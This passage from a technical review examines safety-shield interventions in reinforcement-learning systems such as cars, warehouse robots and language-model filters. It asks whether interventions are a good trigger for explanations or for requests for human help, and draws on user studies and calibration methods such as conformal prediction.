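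This result is less useful for neural networks. A network that chooses from a list of actions typically gives each one at least a tiny probability. Its interference set then contains every situation in which the shield forbids any action, so the set depends on the shield and the environment but not on the policy.

Take the car that is 4 metres from an object, where a pre-shield allows only "brake". Suppose that two policies, with the restrictions lifted, would choose as follows:

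| | Brake | Keep speed | In the interference set? | Action behind the pre-shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | Brake |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | Brake |

Policy B is far more dangerous than policy A, but neither the interference set nor a record of the car's actions distinguishes them. They differ only in the probability they assign to the forbidden action, which is 0.01 for A and 0.90 for B. Averaging a policy's probability of forbidden actions over all steps would give pre-shields a natural equivalent of the intervention rate.

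The 0.90 is weak evidence if policy B trained behind the pre-shield, because the policy then never tried "keep speed" at this distance. The number may be left over from the random initial weights or carried over from longer distances where keeping speed was fine. An explanation that began "The car wanted to keep its speed" would then have almost no evidence behind it. A post-shield provides firmer evidence because the policy proposed the action.

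### More interventions, equal or better performance

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens to a shielded policy when the physical system changes, as it does when brakes wear out or engineers redesign a part. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, placed at random in each episode. The policy sets the driving force and the rate of turning, and the shield substitutes the closest safe values. For each obstacle, the shield requires that

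distance to the obstacle − mv²/(2F) ≥ 0,

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The second term is the braking distance.

The researchers trained five policies on a vehicle with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes per setting, with forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and masses from 0.4 to 1.6. They tested the original shield, a shield updated to match the new vehicle, and an updated shield after either a little more training or complete retraining.

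With the original shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when it was heavy or had weak brakes. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions but raised the intervention rate for vehicles with weak brakes, because they need more distance to stop. At a speed of 2, the original vehicle needs a distance of 1 × 2²/(2 × 2) = 1, while a vehicle with a braking force of 0.5 needs 4. The updated shield therefore keeps the weaker-braked vehicle four times as far from the obstacle, so it has to correct many actions that would have been safe for the original vehicle.

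These extra interventions respond to a real danger, but the danger comes from the brakes, and the policy has not changed. A message that blamed the policy would lead a developer to inspect the neural network when the brakes need repair. By contrast, the original shield does not intervene at a distance of 3, although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A low rate from an outdated shield therefore does not show that the vehicle is safe.

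The rate was also higher for lighter vehicles and for those with more accelerating force. In these settings the policies earned similar or higher rewards and reached the goal about as often or more often. Stolz and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but a likely reason is that these vehicles gain speed faster, so they reach the goal sooner and run into the shield's limits more often on the way.

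Stolz and colleagues considered the intervention rate as one of several measures that could show when a policy no longer suits its system, but concluded that more interventions can accompany better performance. A limit on the median reward per episode was more informative and identified most of the settings in which performance had dropped. They advise combining it with other measures, because a policy can earn a high reward in ways its designers did not intend.

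The experiment used one simple simulated task, and the researchers expect larger effects in more complex systems. It measured how well the vehicle drove, not whether anyone needed an explanation. A passenger in the light, fast vehicle might want to know why it keeps braking, even if it arrives early. But the results show that a high intervention rate is not proof that something has gone wrong.

### Policies that rely on the shield

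Training can affect the rate even more than the vehicle does. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two training methods, one that punishes a blocked action and one that gives it the replacement action's reward. Only the first gives the policy a reason to stop proposing the blocked action.

Consider the car near the object again, and suppose that braking earns a reward of 1 now and 9 over the rest of the journey. Whenever the policy proposes "keep speed", the shield makes the car brake instead. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, the policy learns these values:

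| Proposed action | Executed action | Value if it earns the replacement's reward | Value with a punishment of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Keep speed | Brake | 1 + 9 = 10 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

If the blocked action earns the same reward as its replacement, proposing either one has the same value. Further training makes the estimate of 10 more accurate but doesn't break the tie, so the policy can keep proposing "keep speed" forever, and the shield will intervene each time. This is not a problem for Alshiekh and colleagues, since the car still brakes and the shield stays active after training, but it is a problem for anyone who treats each intervention as new information.

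A punishment breaks the tie, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions.

Markgraf and colleagues analyse the same effect, which they call "action aliasing", in filters that project actions. In the earlier example, requests for 2.0 and 5.0 both led to an acceleration of 1.9, so they would earn the same reward. Many learning methods improve a policy in small steps towards actions of slightly higher value. Beyond the safe limit the value stays the same, so these methods have no direction in which to improve the policy.

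The researchers illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to return to a stable position. They fixed one state, trained a network to estimate the value of each action, and updated the policy's action 50 times. Without a filter, it moved to the best action, which was also a safe one. With the filter in place, it never entered the safe set. (An imperfect estimate of the values can actually help, they point out, because its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow.)

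Their paper also proves that the best possible return is the same whether engineers treat the filter as part of the environment or the policy. A policy that depends on the filter at every step can therefore earn as much reward as one that never needs it, so a developer cannot tell from the reward alone which kind they have trained.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the squared size of the correction:

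penalty = w · ‖a − ã‖².

Here a is the proposed action, ã is the executed one, and the engineer chooses the weight w. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for a request of 2.0 and 9.61 for a request of 5.0, so it again favors the smaller request.

Markgraf and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2. In a pendulum-balancing task, large weights could make performance significantly worse when the researchers treated the filter as part of the environment. In a navigation task, every remedy slightly reduced performance for one of the two learning algorithms they tested. The shortest safe route in that task runs close to obstacles, and the most rewarding actions often lie just outside the safe set. The penalty discouraged the policy from going near the limit, where the best route was.

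An engineer can thus lower the intervention rate by raising w, but this doesn't make the executed behaviour safer and sometimes makes the policy worse at its task. Comparing the rates of two policies is fair only if they trained with the same method and penalty. If a policy trained without a penalty, "this policy relies on the shield to limit its acceleration" would explain its interventions more accurately than a long series of reports that it made a mistake.

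### False interventions

A count of interventions would be far more informative if it separated necessary interventions from false ones, where nothing bad would have happened without the intervention. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to limit false interventions in language models, which write responses in small pieces of text called tokens. For each candidate token, a filter estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. If V is below a threshold c, the filter rejects the token and tries another.

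The filter resembles a post-shield but estimates risk differently. A probabilistic shield's risk is calculated as if the safest possible behaviour will follow the action, whereas V is calculated as if the model will carry on in its usual way. A low V is a more natural basis for a warning because it is a forecast of what will probably happen, rather than a calculation of what the system could still avoid.

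Einbinder and colleagues count at most one false intervention per response, however many tokens the filter rejects. Their false-intervention rate is the share of safe responses from the unfiltered model that the filter would have changed. If every prompt has the same probability p of a safe response, they prove that

false-intervention rate ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

Their proof uses the theory of martingales, a kind of random process, but a simple count leads to the same bound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses would end safely, the other 100 would not, and the threshold is 0.2. When V first drops below 0.2, a response has less than a one in five chance of ending safely. So for each safe response the filter changes, it changes on average more than four unsafe ones. Since there are only 100 unsafe responses, it can change at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8 per cent of the 900. With a threshold of 0.5,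 the limit is 100 safe responses, or 11 per cent.

The bound requires the true V, but in practice a small neural network estimates it. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on responses from the unfiltered model that ended safely, using the lowest estimate of V in each. With 999 such responses and a target rate of 5 per cent, their formula selects the highest threshold that leaves no more than 49 of these minimums below it. The guarantee then holds on average for new safe responses from the same source, however poor the estimates are. But poor estimates lead to a lower threshold, so the filter misses more unsafe responses. In experiments with three fairly small language models, the measured rate closely followed the target.

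Most interventions can be unnecessary even when the false-intervention rate is low. On HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training and testing assistants, another language model judged 84 per cent of the unfiltered responses harmless. In one test with a target false-intervention rate of 45 per cent, the filter raised this share to 93.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 responses, a filter at that target would change about 378 of the 840 harmless ones. Since only 160 were harmful, at least 70 per cent of its interventions would be false. This may be acceptable for a filter that quietly picks a different word, but not for a system that alerts a person each time, which needs high precision.

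The method would be harder to apply to a physical shield. A developer can test a language model's filter by letting the model finish a response without it, but letting a car continue towards a pedestrian to test its shield would be too dangerous, so the calibration would have to come from a simulator. The calibration would also lose its guarantee after the kind of change that Stolz and colleagues studied, because runs of a vehicle with worn brakes no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

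### Counts that could trigger an explanation

A trigger has to be available when the system decides whether to explain itself. The false-intervention rate can't serve as one because it requires knowing how events would have turned out. It is useful earlier, when engineers set the threshold. The interference set is also a tool for analysis before deployment.

The start of an event and the size of a correction are both available immediately. In the warehouse log, sending a message only at the start of each event would reduce 40 messages to three, if ten quiet steps end an event. Sending one only for corrections above 0.5 metres per second would leave a single message, about the person. The size threshold works only if the filter records what the policy proposed, and it could fail badly for a policy trained without a penalty. Training would not have discouraged that policy from proposing speeds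 far above the safe limit, so it might propose full speed where a slightly lower speed is safe, and the large corrections that followed would mean very little.

The intervention rate can only be measured over a period of time, so it is a poor reason to interrupt an operator but a reasonable one to notify a developer. A high rate alone is not very informative. A change is more useful if the policy, shield and threshold have stayed the same, because the cause must then be in the vehicle, its sensors or its surroundings. For example, a robot whose rate rises from 4 to 9 per cent within a week may have started working in a busier part of the warehouse. Worn brakes would not necessarily raise the rate, since a shield that still assumes good brakes would not intervene earlier.

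## Do interventions happen when people want an explanation?

A program can easily detect when an event starts or how large a correction is, but neither shows whether anyone wants an explanation. In studies of this question, people mostly want one when a machine surprises them, fails, or gets into a risky situation. A shield only estimates risk and has no information about what people expect.

### Surprise as a trigger

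In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured how surprise relates to wanting an explanation. These robots choose their actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. In the paper's main example, a user asks a kitchen robot to move the cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot drives past the cups and opens the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full.

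The 33 participants, all from universities, read between three and six scenarios of this sort. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. Across 120 answers, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.93 to 5.62. This does not mean that people became three times as likely to want one. The fitted model is odds = 0.22 × 3.30ˢ, where s is the surprise rating, and it gives these probabilities:

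| Surprise rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of wanting an explanation | 42% | 71% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

The 42 per cent is high for people who were not surprised at all. Every scenario contained an action that the researchers thought users would not expect, so the study can't show how often people want explanations of routine behaviour. The regression also appears to treat the 120 answers as independent, although they came from only 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow.

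Wang and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of actions the user expects to follow. Before doing b after a, the robot checks whether b is in N(a). If not, it explains b and adds b to N(a), so the same pair never triggers a second explanation. Engineers can start with empty sets, so that the robot explains every pair once, or fill in obvious pairs such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets, because someone who asked for a clean kitchen expects the robot to go there, while someone else in the house may not.

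This algorithm checks the action the robot is about to carry out against a person's expectations, whereas a shield checks the action the policy proposes against a safety rule. People see only what the robot does, so they can be surprised by an odd action but not by the fact that a shield substituted it for another.

The algorithm is crude because it uses only pairs of actions and ignores the situation. For example, once a car had explained why it went from keeping its speed to braking at a red light, it would not explain the same change on an empty road. Wang and colleagues built the algorithm into a simulated household robot but have not yet tested it with users.

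Older systems generate explanations when events differ from what the machine predicted. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, ARTUE, which looks for a hidden cause when its observations differ from its plan's predictions. That trigger would miss the dishwasher example, where everything goes according to the robot's plan and only the user is confused.

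A system can better predict what someone expects if they have just told it what they want. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated taxi. Its system is the closest to the proposal of the published work found. The passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. At each decision, a language model compares the request with the car's action and surroundings, and triggers an explanation only if the action conflicts with the request for a safety reason. For example, if the passenger has asked to go faster and the car slows down for a traffic light, another model writes a sentence or two about the light.

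The taxi overrides a passenger's request when safety requires it. It has no shield to override its policies' actions, because the policies learned to obey the traffic rules through rewards and penalties. Braoui and colleagues evaluated the explanations on their own, without participants. They found the explanations most effective when the taxi had to delay or override a request to stay safe, and of little value for small changes in speed.

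### Failures, risks and red lights

People strongly want an explanation when a robot fails. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks that the robot could not do. They then rated possible responses from the robot, such as saying why it had acted as it did, apologising or asking for help. Saying why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

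Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a video of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants didn't know this. The versions of the video differed in how the robot moved its arm, if at all, and in whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. A shield that blocks a requested handover could produce a similar scene, so people would probably want an explanation for that intervention too.

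On the road, people also ask about things unrelated to failure. In the *TimelyTale* study (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 29 passengers rode along a 14.8-kilometre route in what they believed was a self-driving car, while a trained driver sat hidden behind a mirrored partition. Passengers could read, eat or use their phones, and said "now" whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing. They asked an average of 4.5 times in about half an hour, but two never asked and one asked 19 times.

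Stopping accounted for 30 per cent of the actions passengers asked about, slowing down for 23 per cent, turning for 17 per cent and changing lanes for 14 per cent. When they also wanted a reason, it most often concerned traffic lights. Much of this was ordinary driving by a competent human, so a shield would have had nothing to block. A system that explained only its interventions would have left most of these passengers' questions unanswered.

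Passengers in *TimelyTale* asked for explanations more often while they relaxed or looked out of the window than while they read or used a phone, although the researchers call this analysis preliminary. Someone absorbed in a phone may not notice what the car does. The researchers also trained models to predict the requests, and identified the car's movements and the passenger's physiological responses as key inputs. Whether a passenger can feel a manoeuvre may therefore predict their wish for an explanation better than whether a shield caused it.

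The evidence on risk is more encouraging for the proposal. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) compared visual explanations that passengers saw constantly with ones that appeared only in risky situations, also on real roads. They concluded that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to show explanations, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) report that passengers in that study preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to a constant stream. They also report that *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), which scored the need for an explanation from 0 to 1 at each moment of a drive, found a similar preference for explanations during near-crashes and emergencies.

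A probabilistic shield already calculates risks, but it intervenes based on the risk of a particular action, while passengers respond to the risk of the situation. If another car cuts in sharply and the policy brakes correctly, the shield does not need to intervene, even though the passenger has just had a near-crash. The shield's risk estimates for the state as a whole might be a better trigger for explanations than its interventions.

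### Speaking every time, sometimes or never

A system that explains too much annoys people, and one that explains too little leaves them guessing. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested this trade-off with 41 people who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality car. On one set of rides, the car spoke immediately at each of six kinds of event. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed these choices in advance. Passengers rated each communication decision from 1 to 7:

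| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriateness, always → selective | Usefulness, always → selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
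| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

The mild slowdown is the closest match to a small correction by a shield. Silence suited passengers much better than an announcement. They rated how much the car interrupted them at 4.39 with the announcement and 2.20 with silence, though they still found the announcement more useful.

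At the pedestrian crossing, passengers were watching the road and could see why the car had stopped, yet they did not find silence more appropriate. Some wanted confirmation that the car had noticed the pedestrian, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". These passengers wanted a message for reassurance, and a shield intervention is a poor cue for that because it happens only when the policy has chosen badly. When the policy stops for the pedestrian without help, which is the reassuring case, there is no intervention to trigger a message.

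Averaged over all events, the selective car scored 2.14 for interruption and the car that always spoke scored 3.71. Trust was nearly the same, at 4.96 and 4.95. The more passengers trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they tended to find the selective car relative to the other (correlation 0.79), so a trigger that suits one passenger may worry another.

These ratings also depend on the rest of the ride. Both cars gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers found it slightly more interruptive from the selective car (2.46 against 1.90), perhaps because speech stands out more on a quiet ride. Since each event came with only one activity and one selective response, the experiment can't separate their effects. All participants were between 19 and 30.

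Few experiments compare explaining always, on request and never. Wang and colleagues mention one by Chiou and colleagues (2022), set in a virtual search-and-rescue task, and report that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. This comparison matters because explaining on request requires no trigger. If it worked as well as a trigger based on interventions, it would be the better choice for anyone who is free to ask, because it is simpler.

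In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) found no clear benefit from giving people explanations. The analysis covered 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received shorter ones that said why the system had done one thing instead of another, and a third received none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than none. In two of the six scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Like people who receive an explanation because a shield intervened, these participants had not asked for one.

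### Before or after the manoeuvre

People seem to prefer a car to explain a manoeuvre before making it rather than afterwards. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator with a fully automated car that did unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or stopping for a police vehicle. Each person took four drives. In one the car gave no explanation, in another it explained 7 seconds before acting, in another it explained within 1 second after acting, and in another it explained and then asked permission.

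Trust ratings were significantly higher when the explanation came first than in each of the other three conditions. Averaged across the "before" and "after" drives, trust was no higher than without explanations. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Each condition had its own three events, so part of the difference in trust may come from the events rather than the timing.

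It would be hard for a post-shield to give seven seconds' notice, because it receives each action only when the policy proposes it. In the cruise-control example, even a message sent at the first intervention would have given the passenger less than two seconds' notice of the braking. To give more, the system would have to predict several steps ahead what the policy will propose and whether the shield will block it. This may be feasible in a predictable environment, but if a prediction were wrong, the system would announce a manoeuvre that never happens.

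Asking permission would not solve this, because the shield would still have to block the unsafe action while waiting for an answer. Du and colleagues also found that people thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent than the one that announced what it would do.

An explanation that comes late can still be worth giving. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, explanations given after a car had asked the driver to take over did not significantly increase trust, but they did improve drivers' perceived understanding of the system. In *When2Talk*, a 20-second delay made messages seem more appropriate without significantly reducing their usefulness. Hamid and colleagues delayed messages only for passengers who were busy with a phone, and only when the information would still matter later. Information about a blocked drop-off point still matters after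 20 seconds, but the reason for a swerve that has already ended may not.

### Four combinations of intervention and surprise

An intervention can surprise people or escape their notice, and they can be surprised when there was no intervention. A passenger in a shielded car might experience all four combinations on one trip:

| | The passenger is surprised | The passenger is not surprised |
|---|---|---|
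| **The shield intervenes** | The car swerves away from a parked van although nobody is in sight | The shield lowers the speed from 10.0 to 9.8 metres per second |
| **The shield does not intervene** | The car leaves the motorway two exits early to avoid a queue | The car stops at a red light |

The proposal is meant for cases like the swerve. The shield plans ahead, and its world model includes the possibility that a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, so the shield acts before any hazard is visible. The passenger probably wants an explanation, and the intervention would trigger one.

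A message about the small reduction in speed would interrupt someone who had not noticed it. Taking the motorway exit is reasonable and breaks no safety rule, so a trigger based on interventions would miss it, as it would miss the dishwasher robot. Most people need no message about the red light, although the requests in *TimelyTale* suggest that this depends on the passenger.

Shields can also prevent surprise. When the enforcer in the cruise-control example suppressed the command to accelerate, the car didn't speed up, and a passenger couldn't have known that it might have. The warehouse robot that headed for a person is a more serious example. The person saw it slow down as it approached, as they would have expected, so the most important intervention in that log may have been the least surprising. By contrast, a very cautious shield might surprise people a great deal by stopping the robot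 several times a day for no visible reason, even when there was very little danger.

How useful interventions are as a trigger depends on how often they coincide with a wish for an explanation, and how often each occurs without the other. Suppose that a passenger wants five explanations on a half-hour ride, close to the average in *TimelyTale*, and that the shield intervenes 20 times. If two of the five wishes coincide with interventions, a car that explains every intervention gives 18 unwanted explanations and leaves three wishes unmet. Now suppose that the passenger can feel only four of the interventions, including the two they wonder about. A car that explains only those four gives two unwanted explanations. No filter on interventions can meet the other three wishes, because they arise when the shield does not intervene.

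These counts are invented. No published study appears to measure how often shield interventions surprise people, so the link between interventions and surprise is an inference from research on other kinds of robots and cars. The method used in *TimelyTale* could test it fairly directly. Researchers would record a shield's interventions in a simulator while passengers say "now" whenever they want an explanation, then count how many requests fall within a few seconds of an intervention. They would also need to compare that count with the number expected by chance.

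### Wanting and needing

Most of these studies measure what people want or how they feel about a message, which can differ from what they need. A person needs an explanation if, without it, they would make a worse decision or fail to correct a fault. The passenger who wonders about a red light wants an explanation but doesn't need one. The passenger watching a video on the way to a blocked drop-off point may want to be left alone, but needs to know that they will have to walk.

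The warehouse robot's developer needs to know that the policy drove at a person, even though neither the developer nor the person was surprised at the time. The shield's log would report this, but a trigger based on surprise would not. If nobody noticed an intervention, that is a reason to record it for developers. It is a reason for silence only toward passengers and bystanders who have nothing to decide.

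Trust is a poor measure of whether people got what they needed. *TimelyTale* argues that explanations should match people's trust to what the vehicle can do, which sometimes means lowering that trust. An honest explanation of an intervention might be that the policy chose a dangerous action and the shield stopped it. A passenger who heard that several times could reasonably trust the policy less, and an experiment that counted this as a failure would penalise the explanation for being informative.

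## Which problems does a shield miss, and what else could signal them?

A shield intervenes only when a proposed action fails its check. Some serious problems never cause a failed check, so a system that alerts people only after interventions would miss them. Researchers have developed several other triggers, mostly for robots that ask people for help, that catch some of these problems.

### Problems without interventions

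A shield can miss a hazard that its safety specification leaves out. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A shield that keeps the robot's arm from hitting people and cupboards would let it microwave the metal bowl, because its specification contains nothing about microwaves.

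The world model may also be wrong, for example if a shield assumes good brakes and the vehicle's are worn. Even a correct model doesn't help if the sensors are wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In the example of the car that must brake when an object is less than 5 metres away, the shield lets the car keep its speed if the object is 4 metres away but the sensor reads 8. The policy usually receives the same reading, so it probably makes the same mistake and doesn't conflict with the shield.

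Poor performance often breaks no safety rule, as when a delivery drone circles a park all afternoon. Even a rule that the drone must eventually arrive isn't broken by circling, because the drone might still get there. Logicians call such a requirement a liveness property, and a shield can enforce one only indirectly, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. A deadline such as "reach the target within 30 minutes" can be definitively missed, but a shield enforcing it would still let the drone circle until it had just enough time left to arrive.

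Finally, risk can accumulate through actions that the shield allows, as in the earlier chain of four decisions, where the policy takes a 10 per cent risk each time under a 10 per cent limit. The shield never intervenes, although the total passes the limit at the second risky action:

| Risky actions | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
| 3 | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
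| 4 | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses two stricter designs. One forbids the risky action everywhere, which works in this chain but can leave the agent with no permitted action in other environments. The other allows the action only once, so the agent is restricted for having taken a risk even though nothing went wrong.

An easier option might be to leave the shield alone and have a monitor add up the risks it has allowed. After four risky actions the sum would be 40 per cent, slightly more than the true risk of 34 per cent, and the monitor could notify a developer long before the sum got that high. In environments where even the safest action carries some risk, the monitor should add only each choice's extra risk over the safest action, or it would count the same background risk at every step. This suggestion has not been tested.

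### Asking when several answers are plausible

The robot with the two bowls should ask which one the user means. Ren and colleagues built a system called KnowNo to decide when to ask. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. Language models can be confidently wrong, so the robot can't rely on these probabilities directly. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability:

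1. Engineers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example they calculate κ = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high κ means that the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the 400 values of κ. With ε = 0.15, the threshold q is the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
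4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose that q is 0.8, so options need a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.92 and 0.04, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter ε in the calculation, so that the guarantee holds for almost any set of 400 examples and not only on average. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step.)

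KnowNo's guarantee limits how often the robot goes wrong, but not how often it asks for help unnecessarily. With a worse language model, KnowNo keeps its guarantee by asking more often. In tests on kitchen tasks, it asked for help 67 per cent of the time with one model and 86 per cent with another that was biased towards certain multiple-choice letters. Einbinder and colleagues' calibration for language-model filters instead limits false interventions, but not missed ones.

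In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it didn't know. It completed 74 per cent of trials, against a target of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. That many questions may be reasonable from a robot that has to learn someone's tastes, but they would be exhausting from a fleet of warehouse robots.

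The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the robot sees the objects correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. These assumptions often fail. In the kitchen tests, where the target was 85 per cent, the robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

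*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this last weakness. The robot draws several possible movements from its policy, predicts each outcome with a learned world model, and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After conformal calibration, the robot acts if a single movement remains and asks what the person wants if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot can't do the task and asks a person to correct its movements. This distinction saves effort because answering a question takes much less work than guiding a robot arm.

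### Uncertainty inside the policy

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements without planning in words. The model produces these movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Each token comes with a probability distribution, and the spread of that distribution is a natural measure of uncertainty, usually calculated as the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The entropy is about 0.24 bits if the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 2 bits if it gives each of them 0.25.

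In *Ask Before You Act* (Karli and colleagues, 2025), high token entropy prompts the robot to ask a person for a one-step correction, according to Kim and colleagues' survey of robots that handle objects. In a later paper, *INSIGHT* (2025), Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald tested how well such signals work. They recorded a robot arm in a toy kitchen as it attempted tasks such as lifting a carrot. For each token, they calculated the entropy, the improbability of the chosen token, and two estimates that try to separate an ambiguous situation from a gap in the model's knowledge. A small neural network then used the whole sequence of values to predict whether the robot needed help.

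They trained one version of this network on labels from an expert, who marked every step that did not advance the task. Another version learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. For comparison, they also set a plain threshold on entropy by conformal prediction, calibrated to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps that needed help. The table shows precision and the share of needed help that each trigger detected, first in familiar conditions and then with objects moved or replaced:

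| Trigger | Precision, familiar | Detected, familiar | Precision, changed | Detected, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled steps | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
| Network trained on outcomes | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |

In familiar conditions, the entropy threshold met its guarantee, missing only 18 per cent of the steps that needed help. But two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. The published figures imply that about 27 per cent of the steps needed help, so about 27 per cent of requests made at random would have been necessary. A trigger can therefore meet a guarantee about missed cases while barely distinguishing good moments to ask from bad ones.

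The network trained on labelled steps was much better, but after the objects changed it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. This is a serious weakness because a robot is most likely to need help in new conditions. The network also triggered about seven times per failed attempt, so its requests, like interventions, would need to be grouped by some rule.

Uncertainty about movements is an imperfect guide to failure. A policy that is certain about the wrong movement produces no uncertainty signal. Yuan and colleagues point out that a policy can also be uncertain when it isn't about to fail, because there are many good ways to grasp a cup. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) adds that token-based measures mainly reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than noise in the environment.

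### Unfamiliar situations and decisive moments

Another approach is to detect when the robot is in a situation it has no experience of. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that learn by copying a person's demonstrations. It trains several versions of the policy, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The versions propose similar actions in familiar states but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones, where they had nothing to copy, so the variance between their proposals serves as a measure of novelty.

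Other detectors in Kim and colleagues' survey learn what the robot's normal states look like, or predict when it is about to leave them. Many use conformal prediction to set their alarm thresholds. The survey also describes safety filters that treat high uncertainty as a hazard and steer the robot away from unfamiliar states as well as known dangers. These filters intervene when a state is unfamiliar, much as a robust shield intervenes when it lacks data.

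Novelty is a poor measure of how much could go wrong. A robot may never have seen a blue tablecloth, but that rarely matters. Hoque and colleagues give the opposite case of a robot that moves a fork towards a person's mouth. It may have done this hundreds of times but still has very little room for error.

To find such moments, a trigger can measure how much depends on the choice of action. One simple measure is the gap between the best action and the average one,

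gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the policy expects after taking action a in state s. Suppose that the car 4 metres from an object expects 10 from braking and −90 from keeping its speed. The average is −40, so the gap is 50. On an empty road, where the two actions might be worth 9 and 10, the gap is 0.5. An engineer would then pick a threshold somewhere between these values, perhaps from the number of alerts that people can handle.

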